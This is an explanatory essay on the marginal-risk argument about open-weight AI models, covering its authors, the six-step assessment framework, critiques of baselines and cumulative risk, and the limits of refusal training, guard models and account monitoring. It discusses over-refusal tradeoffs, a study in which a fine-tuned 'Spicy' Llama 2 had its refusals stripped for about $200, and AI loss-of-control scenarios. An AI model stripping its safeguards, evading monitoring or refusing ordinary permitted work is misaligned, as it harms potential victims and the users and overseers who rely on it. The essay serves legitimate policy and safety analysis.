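# The marginal-risk school on open AI models: Kapoor, Narayanan and Stanford's CRFM

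## Who makes the marginal-risk case for open models, and what do they claim?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds to any input. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall the files afterward, and users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained in. People who want to restrict such releases usually start from these two facts. A loose group of researchers, most of them around Princeton and Stanford, accepts both facts but disputes what follows from them. They think a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and older tools.

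An open model, in this debate, is one whose weights are widely available, such as Meta's Llama 2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. (The researchers mostly write "foundation model", meaning a large model trained on broad data that others build on.)

Protection against misuse can be placed at several points. Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. A guard model is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Downstream defenses, such as email filters, software patches and a platform's system for taking down abusive images, operate where an attack lands. Someone running an open model can train away the refusals and leave out the guard model, but doesn't control the victim's email filter.

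### The people and their texts

Four researchers appear repeatedly in the marginal-risk work. Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton when the work began, and Arvind Narayanan directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. At Stanford, Percy Liang directed the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Rishi Bommasani led its work on society. CRFM is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

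Their joint work on open models grew out of Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023), held online on September 21. That day the four organizers (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues) wrote in *Is the future of AI open or closed?* that open models have a place but that "open doesn't mean a free for all". The speakers disagreed. Klyman (2023), in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, reports Joelle Pineau of Meta arguing that openness speeds up innovation and William Isaac of Google DeepMind answering that releasing highly capable systems is "not costless". The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho was already asking about marginal risk at the workshop. He wanted to know whether the risk these models add, compared with a world without them, is large enough to call for regulation at all.

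Four publications followed:

- In December 2023, ten authors published a policy brief: Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*.
- On February 27, 2024 came the central text, a position paper with 25 authors: Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it for an oral presentation that year.
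- On March 27, 2024, 21 people sent a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that President Biden had told to report on open models. Stanford HAI (2024) published the response, though the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.
- On October 11, 2024 the ten authors of the brief published a three-page article in the journal *Science*: Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *Considerations for governing open foundation models*.

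"School" is a label of convenience. These people have not all signed the same texts, so any view attributed to the school needs checking against the signatures on a particular text. Only 16 of the paper's 25 authors signed the response to NTIA a month later. The nine who did not sign included the authors from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which submitted their own comments. All three companies have a stake in the debate because they release open models or host open code and models, though the 25 authors state that their views are not necessarily those of their employers. Kapoor and Narayanan also write essays under their own names, in which they go further than the joint texts on what safeguards inside a model can achieve.

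### What sets open models apart

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks to five properties.

The first property is broader access. Developers can restrict who may download the weights, but such limits rarely hold. Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, leaked in March 2023. Expertise and the cost of computing still keep some people out. The second property is greater customization. Users can fine-tune open models (train them further on new data), compress them or remove parts. The 25 authors concede that this "prevents model alignment interventions from being effective", because users can fine-tune those interventions away, and they note that a similar problem arises when a closed developer offers fine-tuning. The third property is that users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to anyone.

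The remaining two properties concern control. Developers cannot rescind access, since copies keep circulating even after the official download disappears. They also cannot monitor or moderate use by default. Companies that host models for customers are a partial exception, because they know which models they are running and could cooperate with the developers.

From these properties the paper derives five benefits, and it attaches a caveat to nearly all of them.

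Open weights spread the power to decide what a model may say or do, which the developer of a closed model holds alone. They also help innovation, for example by letting people improve a model in languages it handles poorly. But open developers generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

Open models help science because researchers can inspect them directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models. Some studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech, also need a model without safety filters. Weights alone are not enough for some research, though. Testing whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data requires that data, which few open developers publish.

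The same gap limits the claim about transparency. Outsiders can probe the weights but cannot learn from them where the data came from, who labeled it, how much energy training took or what harm the model did once in use. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues support openness by citing Stanford's 2023 index of developer transparency, on which open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones. That result covers the companies that chose openness in 2023 and would not automatically hold for the next company to do so.

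The last claimed benefit is competition. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at the cloud rates of February 2024. A small firm that can download the models avoids that expense. Kapoor and colleagues also say that varied customization might reduce monoculture, where many products depend on one model and fail together. They expect little effect on the concentrated markets for chips and computing, however, and according to the response to NTIA, most developers build on the same few open models anyway. The paper describes the size of the economic benefits as "largely undocumented". Evidence on both benefits and risks was therefore thin in 2024, which people tend to leave out when they cite the paper for its findings on risk.

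### Three claims and who signed them

People often treat three claims about marginal risk as one. The claims have different support, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

**Risk should be measured at the margin.** All the joint texts rest on this claim. The brief names two baselines for comparison, closed models and pre-existing technologies such as search engines, and the paper adds "other relevant reference points". The reasoning is that if an open model explains something about a pathogen that Wikipedia also explains, withholding the weights does not keep that information from anyone. The paper develops the idea into a six-step framework for assessing a misuse vector, meaning one specific way of doing deliberate harm. The claim is about method, so it would still hold if open models were found to be very dangerous.

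**Evidence of added risk was thin for most misuse vectors.** This is an empirical claim about the evidence at the time. The brief calls the weakness of that evidence "striking". For the paper, the 25 authors assessed seven studies, one for each of seven misuse vectors, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but does not on its own establish that open models increase the risk. The signatories of the response to NTIA go slightly further, writing that the studies in six of the seven areas "do not provide persuasive evidence". *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter the same week as the brief, makes a stronger claim still, describing the evidence on biological and cyber risks as "overstated".

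None of these texts treats open models as harmless. All of them make an exception for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), here sexual images of real people made or altered with AI, and for child sexual abuse material. Open image generators had already produced a great deal of both, and the brief grants that closed models' safeguards work relatively better here. More tentatively, it grants something similar for voice-cloning scams, because a closed service can deter some people by requiring a credit card and tracing recordings to the accounts that made them. In a blog post about their paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues caution that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later.

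**Defenses should sit mainly downstream.** Here the signatures matter most, because the joint texts support only a weaker version. The brief's wording is that "some interventions" are better aimed at choke points downstream of the model, and it argues this one vector at a time:

- A disinformation campaign has little trouble producing text and much more trouble spreading it, so the platforms that control reach are the better target.
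- A phishing email does its damage through the malware that comes with it, and browsers, operating systems and mail filters already work against that.
- Someone who wants a biological weapon still has to make the pathogen in a laboratory, so screening the customers of companies that sell biological sequences may do more than restricting a chatbot.

Intimate imagery was the one area where the authors thought the added risk was clear. The brief leaves it an "open question" whether acting on downstream platforms works better there, but the newsletter post from the same week calls choke points such as CivitAI "likely to be a more effective target". CivitAI is a site for sharing image models, where users could post bounties for sexual images of real people. The response to NTIA says that the best choke points "may lie downstream".

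The 2024 paper's 25 authors are even more guarded. They consider a crackdown on models tailored to produce NCII feasible and warranted. As a general policy, though, they list hardening downstream targets among measures that governments "can" consider once research has reduced the uncertainty, if the marginal risk proves large enough. The view that protection belongs mostly outside the model is Kapoor and Narayanan's own and cannot fairly be attributed to the paper.

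### Why the same rule costs open developers more

The policy argument starts from the observation that a law can set the same rules for open and closed developers but affect them very differently in practice. Bommasani gave California's SB 1047 as an example in *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI*, a Tech Brew interview about the *Science* article.

Liability for downstream harm is the clearest case. If developers were liable for whatever people generate with their models or derivatives of them, a closed developer could limit its risk by monitoring its users and cutting off their access. Some closed developers are confident enough in this control to cover their customers' copyright risks. An open developer would be liable for what people it doesn't know do with versions of the model it has never seen.

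Watermarking duties, which require a detectable signal in whatever the model generates, are technically difficult for developers of open models to meet. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the watermarks available for language models in 2023 did not survive fine-tuning and worked only if users followed certain procedures, which a malicious user would not do. The newsletter post calls liability and provenance duties together a "de facto ban" on open models.

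The case against licensing is less developed. The brief lists licensing among the rules likely to hurt open developers disproportionately, because they tend to have less money for compliance. A more specific objection is that the licensing proposals of the time would have missed the harm with the best evidence. They covered models that take enormous computing power to train, and the image generators behind the documented abuse took vastly less.

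The burden on open developers is unequal, but it may still be justified, because their inability to monitor users makes misuse easier as well as compliance harder. If open release added a great deal of risk, a rule that fell mostly on open developers might be appropriate. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this when they write that governments should pursue such policies only with "sufficient justification". Their policy conclusion therefore depends on their empirical claim about the added risk, and would weaken if new evidence showed that risk to be greater.

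The group did ask government and industry for some things. The paper calls for open developers to state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to others, and for public funding of risk research that is independent of developers. The response to NTIA suggests disclosure requirements. At the workshop, Ho had recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents.

### What NTIA took from the argument

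NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency adopted marginal risk as its test, defining it much as the response had. It found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and leave open weights unrestricted for now. It also said officials should consider, for each risk, whether it would be better to act on the downstream pathway than on the weights. Bommasani described this to Tech Brew as a "wait-and-see period".

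It is hard to say how much of this came from Princeton and Stanford. NTIA quotes the response and cites the paper for its framework in an endnote to *AI Model Weights*, the web version of the background chapter. But it quotes sixteen other comments in the same note, including ones from Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce, and nearly all the commenters ask for much the same test. At least one of them, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Kapoor and colleagues by name.

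NTIA also added its own condition: a policy restricting weights is justified only if future open models would add risk beyond that of models already released, because a restriction cannot affect files already in circulation. The agency warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another. It also said that waiting for evidence is a problem because researchers mostly study released models, so proof that a model should have stayed closed "might arise only after" its release. To address this, it proposed testing the leading closed models as an early warning and measuring how long open models take to catch up with them, an interval it called the "policymaking runway".

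## How is marginal risk assessed, and is it the right measure?

Kapoor and 24 co-authors based their six-step framework on threat modeling, a standard computer security exercise in which a team writes down who might attack a system, how they would do it and which defenses they would have to get past. They ask much the same questions about one misuse vector at a time, and then ask how much open models increase the risk.

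### The six steps, applied to intimate imagery

The authors applied the whole framework to two examples. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The NCII example therefore shows what kind of evidence persuaded them.

The first step is threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector and specifies who would carry it out and how, since a lone hacker and a government agency have very different resources. Here the people making the images are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both people they know and public figures.

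The second step is to establish how much of this would happen without open models. In this case, a lot already had. People had misused Photoshop this way for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.

The third step covers the technical and legal defenses that exist without open models. Social media platforms can limit the spread of NCII, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Some open-source communities also tried to discourage people from using their software to create NCII, but the authors doubted that this would be enough, because people can get the software in several other ways.

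The fourth step is the comparison itself. Sometimes an open model only repeats what people can already find elsewhere, or adds to a threat that existing defenses can handle, but neither is true of NCII. Once someone has fine-tuned an open image generator to depict a particular person and shared the result, a beginner can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed image generators are also easy to use, but their developers can enforce limits on sexual images of real people, while users of an open model can easily get around such limits. The authors also cite several real incidents.

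The fifth step is to assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including with defenses that nobody has built yet. For NCII, the prospects were poor. Many image generators run on an ordinary phone or laptop, so the authors considered nonproliferation "generally not feasible" and looked instead to action against specially tailored models and against distribution of the images. They were unsure how well new criminal laws would work, since people can share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

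The sixth step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as forecasts of how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will be to run. The authors expected people to keep misusing the image generators already available, even if future ones had robust safeguards. They also noted that misuse could continue on small platforms and the dark web whatever the large platforms did.

They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk at present". They called the analysis preliminary, and it includes no estimate of how many images would exist without open models. The framework sets out what to examine but not how to combine the answers into a quantity, so two analysts could complete all six steps and still disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further by breaking a scenario into parameters, using historical frequencies and expert judgment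 to estimate each one for a world without language models, and then estimating how much the models change it.

### How the seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies and marked each of the six steps as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. Only one study, a 2023 report by Thiel and colleagues on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, clearly addressed all six.

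The other six studies fell short at different steps, but the weakest step overall was the fourth, the evidence of added risk. Four of the seven studies had none and two had some. For example, a study of spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) did not examine whether messages written with open models would get past the defenses in email services and operating systems. A study of disinformation estimated how much a propagandist would save on writing the material but not the cost of distributing it, which the 25 authors thought was probably larger.

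The authors warn that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but their survey has other limits. It covers one study per vector, and the authors chose and scored the studies themselves. They did not require a study to have compared open models with anything else, so some low scores went to researchers who were asking a different question. The survey supports the claim that these studies had not demonstrated added risk, but it can't show whether that risk was small.

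### How the baseline decides the answer

Marginal risk is a difference, so the result depends on which baseline the analyst picks. In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year when they have only web search, 130 once closed models exist, and 135 after someone releases an open model. The release adds 35 attacks a year if the baseline is web search and 5 if it is closed models.

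Both subtractions are correct. The 35 is what AI as a whole has added, including 30 from closed models. The 5 is what this release has added, which is what someone deciding on the release needs to know. That figure rises, and open release looks worse, as closed models' safeguards improve. If closed developers could improve them enough to bring attacks down to 110, an open release that kept attacks at 135 would add 25. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that analysts should examine how well closed models' safeguards work before assuming that a closed release is safer.

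*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute rather than a relative increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Small increases that add up

Now suppose ten open models come out one after another, each slightly more capable than the last, and each adds 5 attacks a year to the existing total. A regulator who accepts any release that adds fewer than 10 would approve all of them. Together they would raise attacks from 130 to 180 a year, even though the regulator would have rejected a single release that added 50.

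The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose authors include Bommasani, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open models and calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". A post from the newsletter The Real AI, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can exploit the rule by splitting a step that looks too risky into several smaller ones.

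The increases in risk add up only if each model gives attackers something new. Ten equally capable models would mostly duplicate one another. But open models keep improving, so the objection is serious.

For any single decision, it is right to compare a new model with those already released, because withholding the tenth model does nothing about the first nine. NTIA reasoned this way when it said that restrictions make sense only if future open models add to the risk from existing ones. But this makes it hard to keep risk from accumulating. A government could apply the reasoning correctly ten times and reach a total risk that it would never have accepted at the start.

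One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Kapoor and colleagues allow a fixed baseline, since theirs can be "possibly hypothetical", but they don't require one, and their paper offers no solution to the problem of accumulating risk.

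The problem has become more pressing because closed developers now use similar reasoning about their own safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI companies' published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with one referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

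Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using it to justify relaxing safeguards because a rival's model is less well protected. A company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The justification is weaker still for accidents, because if one model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second model with the same fault exposes more people to it. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

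Their conditions also apply to the usual defense of open releases, which is that an open model adds little risk because a closed one can do the same thing. That defense depends on attackers knowing how to get the closed model to do it and being able to without much trouble.

Marginal risk assessment can also become circular. Microsoft's framework counts the open models already available as part of its baseline, while defenders of open models compare them with closed ones. If each side measures itself against the other, a lapse by either makes the next lapse by the other look small. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but the companies have not set a clear one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, gave every company less than 25% for defining the risk it will tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify. It also marked Google DeepMind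 down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that as baselines shift, absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

Most of these company provisions came after the 2024 paper, which therefore could not address them. The paper does caution that its framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because the framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and ignores the downsides of not releasing.

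### Who has to prove what?

The framework specifies what evidence a risk assessment needs, but not what should happen when that evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues answer that question in their policy advice by asking for better evidence before governments intervene. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow an advanced model to be open only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that this is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. NTIA had raised a similar worry about waiting for proof.

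*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers the following month, defends the opposite default, that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It argues that a risk estimate has to count for less when confidence in it is low, and that society does not restrict other general-purpose technologies on speculative grounds. It also stresses the downside of caution. If the most capable models are all closed, everyone else depends on a few companies for a technology they can't inspect or adapt.

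The two positions differ over which mistake is worse. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can release it later, although people lose its benefits in the meantime, but a developer can't take back a model once it is released. That asymmetry supports Özcan and colleagues' position for harms on the scale of a pandemic, but it is much less persuasive for ordinary fraud. Their standard could also be impossible to meet, because users can strip the safeguards from any open model, and the evidence would have to come largely from defenses that the developer doesn't control.

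The two sides are closer on procedure than they seem. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept mandatory outside testing before release if it proved necessary, and Özcan and colleagues also want rigorous assessment. They still disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

### Releases that nobody can take back

Two papers from late 2023 set out the case against releasing the weights of future models. Kapoor and colleagues later included both in their survey.

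In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that the models of the time had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they argued that some models in the near future would, and that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. If so, a policy that waits for proof would act too late, because the first model to cross the threshold would already be in circulation.

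Seger and colleagues also explain why the good record of open-source software may not carry over to AI. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually benefits defenders, because attackers could easily have found the flaw anyway, a patch normally fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. With AI models, developers may not know where a failure comes from, the fix is often partial, and nobody can make users install it. Someone who uses an image generator for nude art, for example, would gain nothing from an update that blocks nudity. Seger and colleagues conclude that openness favors attackers more in AI than in software, though they call this tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

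Seger and colleagues ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication, a factor they take from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. This is the marginal-risk question, which they accept but treat as one consideration among several.

Kapoor and colleagues scored only the part of that paper about cyberattacks. They found that it described the threat very broadly, did not identify the attackers, and did not compare open models with web search or closed models. Those are real gaps, but the scoring has little bearing on the paper's main argument, which is about models that did not exist yet.

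In the second paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to find out what would happen if a developer published the weights of a future model that had excellent safeguards. They asked 17 people to pose as would-be bioterrorists and try to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's standard chat model and a "Spicy" version that others had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. They were told to make their evil intent obvious, so that even the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would work and could stand in for better ones.

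The standard model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy model, which cost about $200 to make, nearly always tried. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus within one to three hours, although one came very close.

The experiment showed that removing safeguards was cheap and that the model complied with requests afterward. It did not show how much the model helped, because it had no group with only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues criticized the lack of a comparison with the internet and cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

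Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that even when information is available elsewhere, a model saves a beginner the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. This is plausible, but it is also a claim about marginal risk, and a comparison group could have tested it.

Their broader conclusion, like that of Seger and colleagues, depends on extrapolation. They wrote that current models had arguably not reached the point where the harm of open access outweighs the benefit, but that future models would. Kapoor and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by recommending that analysts reapply the framework as capabilities improve. That works for the next model but not for one already released, because people can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to better tools. The sixth step allows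 analysts to include forecasts of future capability, but Kapoor and colleagues never specify how much weight a forecast should have when direct evidence is lacking.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, keeps the marginal comparison but adds that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm may follow. It proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation and reserves the most intensive pre-release testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That distinction makes sense because an open model that leads the frontier has capabilities people have not yet seen in closed models. When an open model trails the closed frontier, people have already seen what similar capabilities do in closed models, whose developers can still cut off access.

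### Risks without a baseline

The framework covers known forms of deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues say it does not account for "unknown unknowns", and in a footnote they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". They expect other methods will be needed to make up for the framework's limitations.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* draws a similar boundary, recommending marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than those it creates, such as a rogue system. Marginal risk could still be calculated for a new danger, because with a baseline of zero it equals the whole risk. But the second and third steps require a record of past attacks and tested defenses, and no such record exists for an AI takeover.

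The substitution argument also fails for loss of control. An attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from another, but a model that escapes human control is dangerous whatever other models are available. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model could double that chance, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

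When disaster is already very likely, one more developer adds little to the risk, as a commenter on *marginal risk is bs* showed with another invented example. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The commenter was correcting the post's assumption that each developer's marginal share would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers, and the post's author accepted the correction. But the correction strengthens the objection to marginal risk, because each of the three could truthfully say that stopping alone would change very little, even though all three stopping together would remove the danger.

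## What can refusal training and guard models do?

Comparing an open model with a closed one requires knowing how well the closed model's safeguards work. The most familiar safeguard is refusal training. In 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that it helps ordinary users a great deal but does very little to stop determined attackers. (Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, also co-wrote the 2024 paper.) They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. They thought the same limits applied to the other methods developers had used until then on a model after its initial training.

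### Accidents, casual misuse and determined attackers

According to the essay, this training made chatbots fit for the public. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it readily repeated stereotypes from its training data, and the words "Two Muslims walked into a" could be enough to prompt them. Meta released its Galactica model a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT mostly avoided such output, though users could still deliberately trick it into producing some.

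Refusals also help against casual misuse. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Someone like that uses a finished product and has neither the time nor the expertise to set up an open model. The product's developer can restrict its settings, scan for known tricks and block accounts, and app stores could require this kind of monitoring, so no single obstacle has to be perfect.

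However, they call model alignment pointless against "adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget". A government can train its own model. A scammer can use an open model whose refusals have already been removed, or pay someone to remove them. The authors judged the open models of 2023 more than sufficient for scams and disinformation, so a ban on new ones would have come too late. The $200 "Spicy" model that Gopal and colleagues tested supports their claim that a small budget is enough.

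The argument is weaker where open models are not good enough for an attacker's purpose. An attacker who needs the best closed model, and can't train one to match it, has to get past its developer's safeguards. Refusals may delay that attacker until open models catch up, and the delay has some value.

Narayanan and colleagues also compared a chatbot that produces offensive text to a social media platform that misses an offensive post, since a single mistake usually does little harm. They did not extend the comparison to a chatbot with access to someone's email, which a malicious message might cause to reveal personal data. For catastrophic risks, they advised against relying on alignment at all without "fundamental breakthroughs".

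### Why a model can't tell phishing from marketing

In 2023, the problem with refusals was that attackers could get around them. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more fundamental problem in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that even if nobody could remove or bypass the refusals, the model would still lack the information it needs to decide what to refuse.

Their main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to one person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to open an attachment. The text contains nothing malicious, because the harm is in the attachment or linked web page, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore also have to refuse to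 write ordinary emails, including marketing.

They apply the same reasoning to other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterward. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

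Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They treat the output of memorized copyrighted text similarly. They argue that safety has to cover much more than the model, not that aligning models is "useless".

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an exception too, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in an image has consented. A model can refuse all NCII only by refusing all intimate imagery. They still call this a worthwhile tradeoff, which many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

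The correction appears in a footnote, but it changes the argument. If a developer can sensibly refuse a whole category of requests, missing context doesn't rule out protection inside the model. The protection would block some legitimate use, and the developer has to decide whether it is still worthwhile. Refusing all requests to write emails clearly isn't. Refusing a narrow set of questions about making viruses more transmissible might be, even though some of the people asking would be vaccine researchers. The bioengineering example also requires a developer to be *sure* that a model couldn't help, a very high standard that email filters don't meet either.

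Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter Jural Networks, made a related objection that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). O'Keefe argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles imply, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that defenses against misuse must "primarily" be outside the model. But they start from a strong presumption in favor of such defenses, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

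### What a second model can add

The 2023 essay expressly leaves out filtering by a separate model, and Narayanan and Kapoor's later arguments about misuse don't directly assess guard models either. The closest to a statement from either of them is in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report with 20 authors, including Kapoor, on a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. The report describes guard models as useful but "far from perfect", and deals mainly with accidents and misuse by people of limited skill. Applying the context argument to guard models is therefore an inference from the essays.

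A guard model that receives only the text of a phishing email has no more context than the model that wrote it. It can still catch obviously harmful requests, including some that the main model fails to refuse.

When malicious requests are rare, even a fairly accurate guard model can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose people send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the guard catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It blocks 900 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious. These numbers are invented, and a 90% catch rate is optimistic for misuse like phishing. The developer can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more malicious requests.

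One example is Llama Guard 4, an open guard model from Meta that can screen inputs, outputs or both. According to NVIDIA, which hosts it, Meta cut down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and trained what remained on about three text-only examples for each one that included images. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Meta's internal test, the previous version, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged 4% of harmless items, compared with 15.2% for GPT-4 doing the same job. At those rates, Llama Guard 3 would block 39,960 legitimate requests in the invented example, and GPT-4 would block 151,848.

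Llama Guard 3 also had an F1 score of 0.939, against 0.805 for GPT-4. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The score depends heavily on how common harmful items are. The guard in the invented example would score about 0.92 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but only about 0.03 on the million requests. A high F1 on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often a guard will obstruct ordinary users.

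François and colleagues add that guard models slow a system down and take up memory, which matters on a phone, and that they can be biased. Early versions of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments, rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Most of the filters that François and colleagues compared worked only in English. NVIDIA has since released a guard model that covers nine languages.

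A company building a product on an open model has good reason to add a guard model, but someone running the weights privately for a harmful purpose does not. Guard models therefore protect a product's users much more than they protect third parties from a determined attacker.

### Monitoring accounts instead of single requests

Narayanan and Kapoor call detecting misuse afterward "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into the model. A company that hosts a model can look at many requests from the same account, sometimes hundreds, and its analysts can take their time over them. They may also be able to match the requests to an attack that has since happened, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text.

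The guard from the previous example shows why the history helps. Suppose two customers send 200 requests each. One is honest, and the guard wrongly flags about 10 of their requests. Half of the other customer's requests are malicious, and the guard flags about 95 in total. The host can easily tell the accounts apart even though it can't trust any single flag. In practice the difference would be less clear. A guard's mistakes are not random, so a virologist's account might attract many wrong flags, and an attacker could divide the work among several accounts.

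Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this gives closed models a potential safety advantage, and that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some attackers. In 2024 they could not say how large the advantage was, because developers published so little about their monitoring. One exception was Microsoft and OpenAI's account of how they had disrupted hacking groups.

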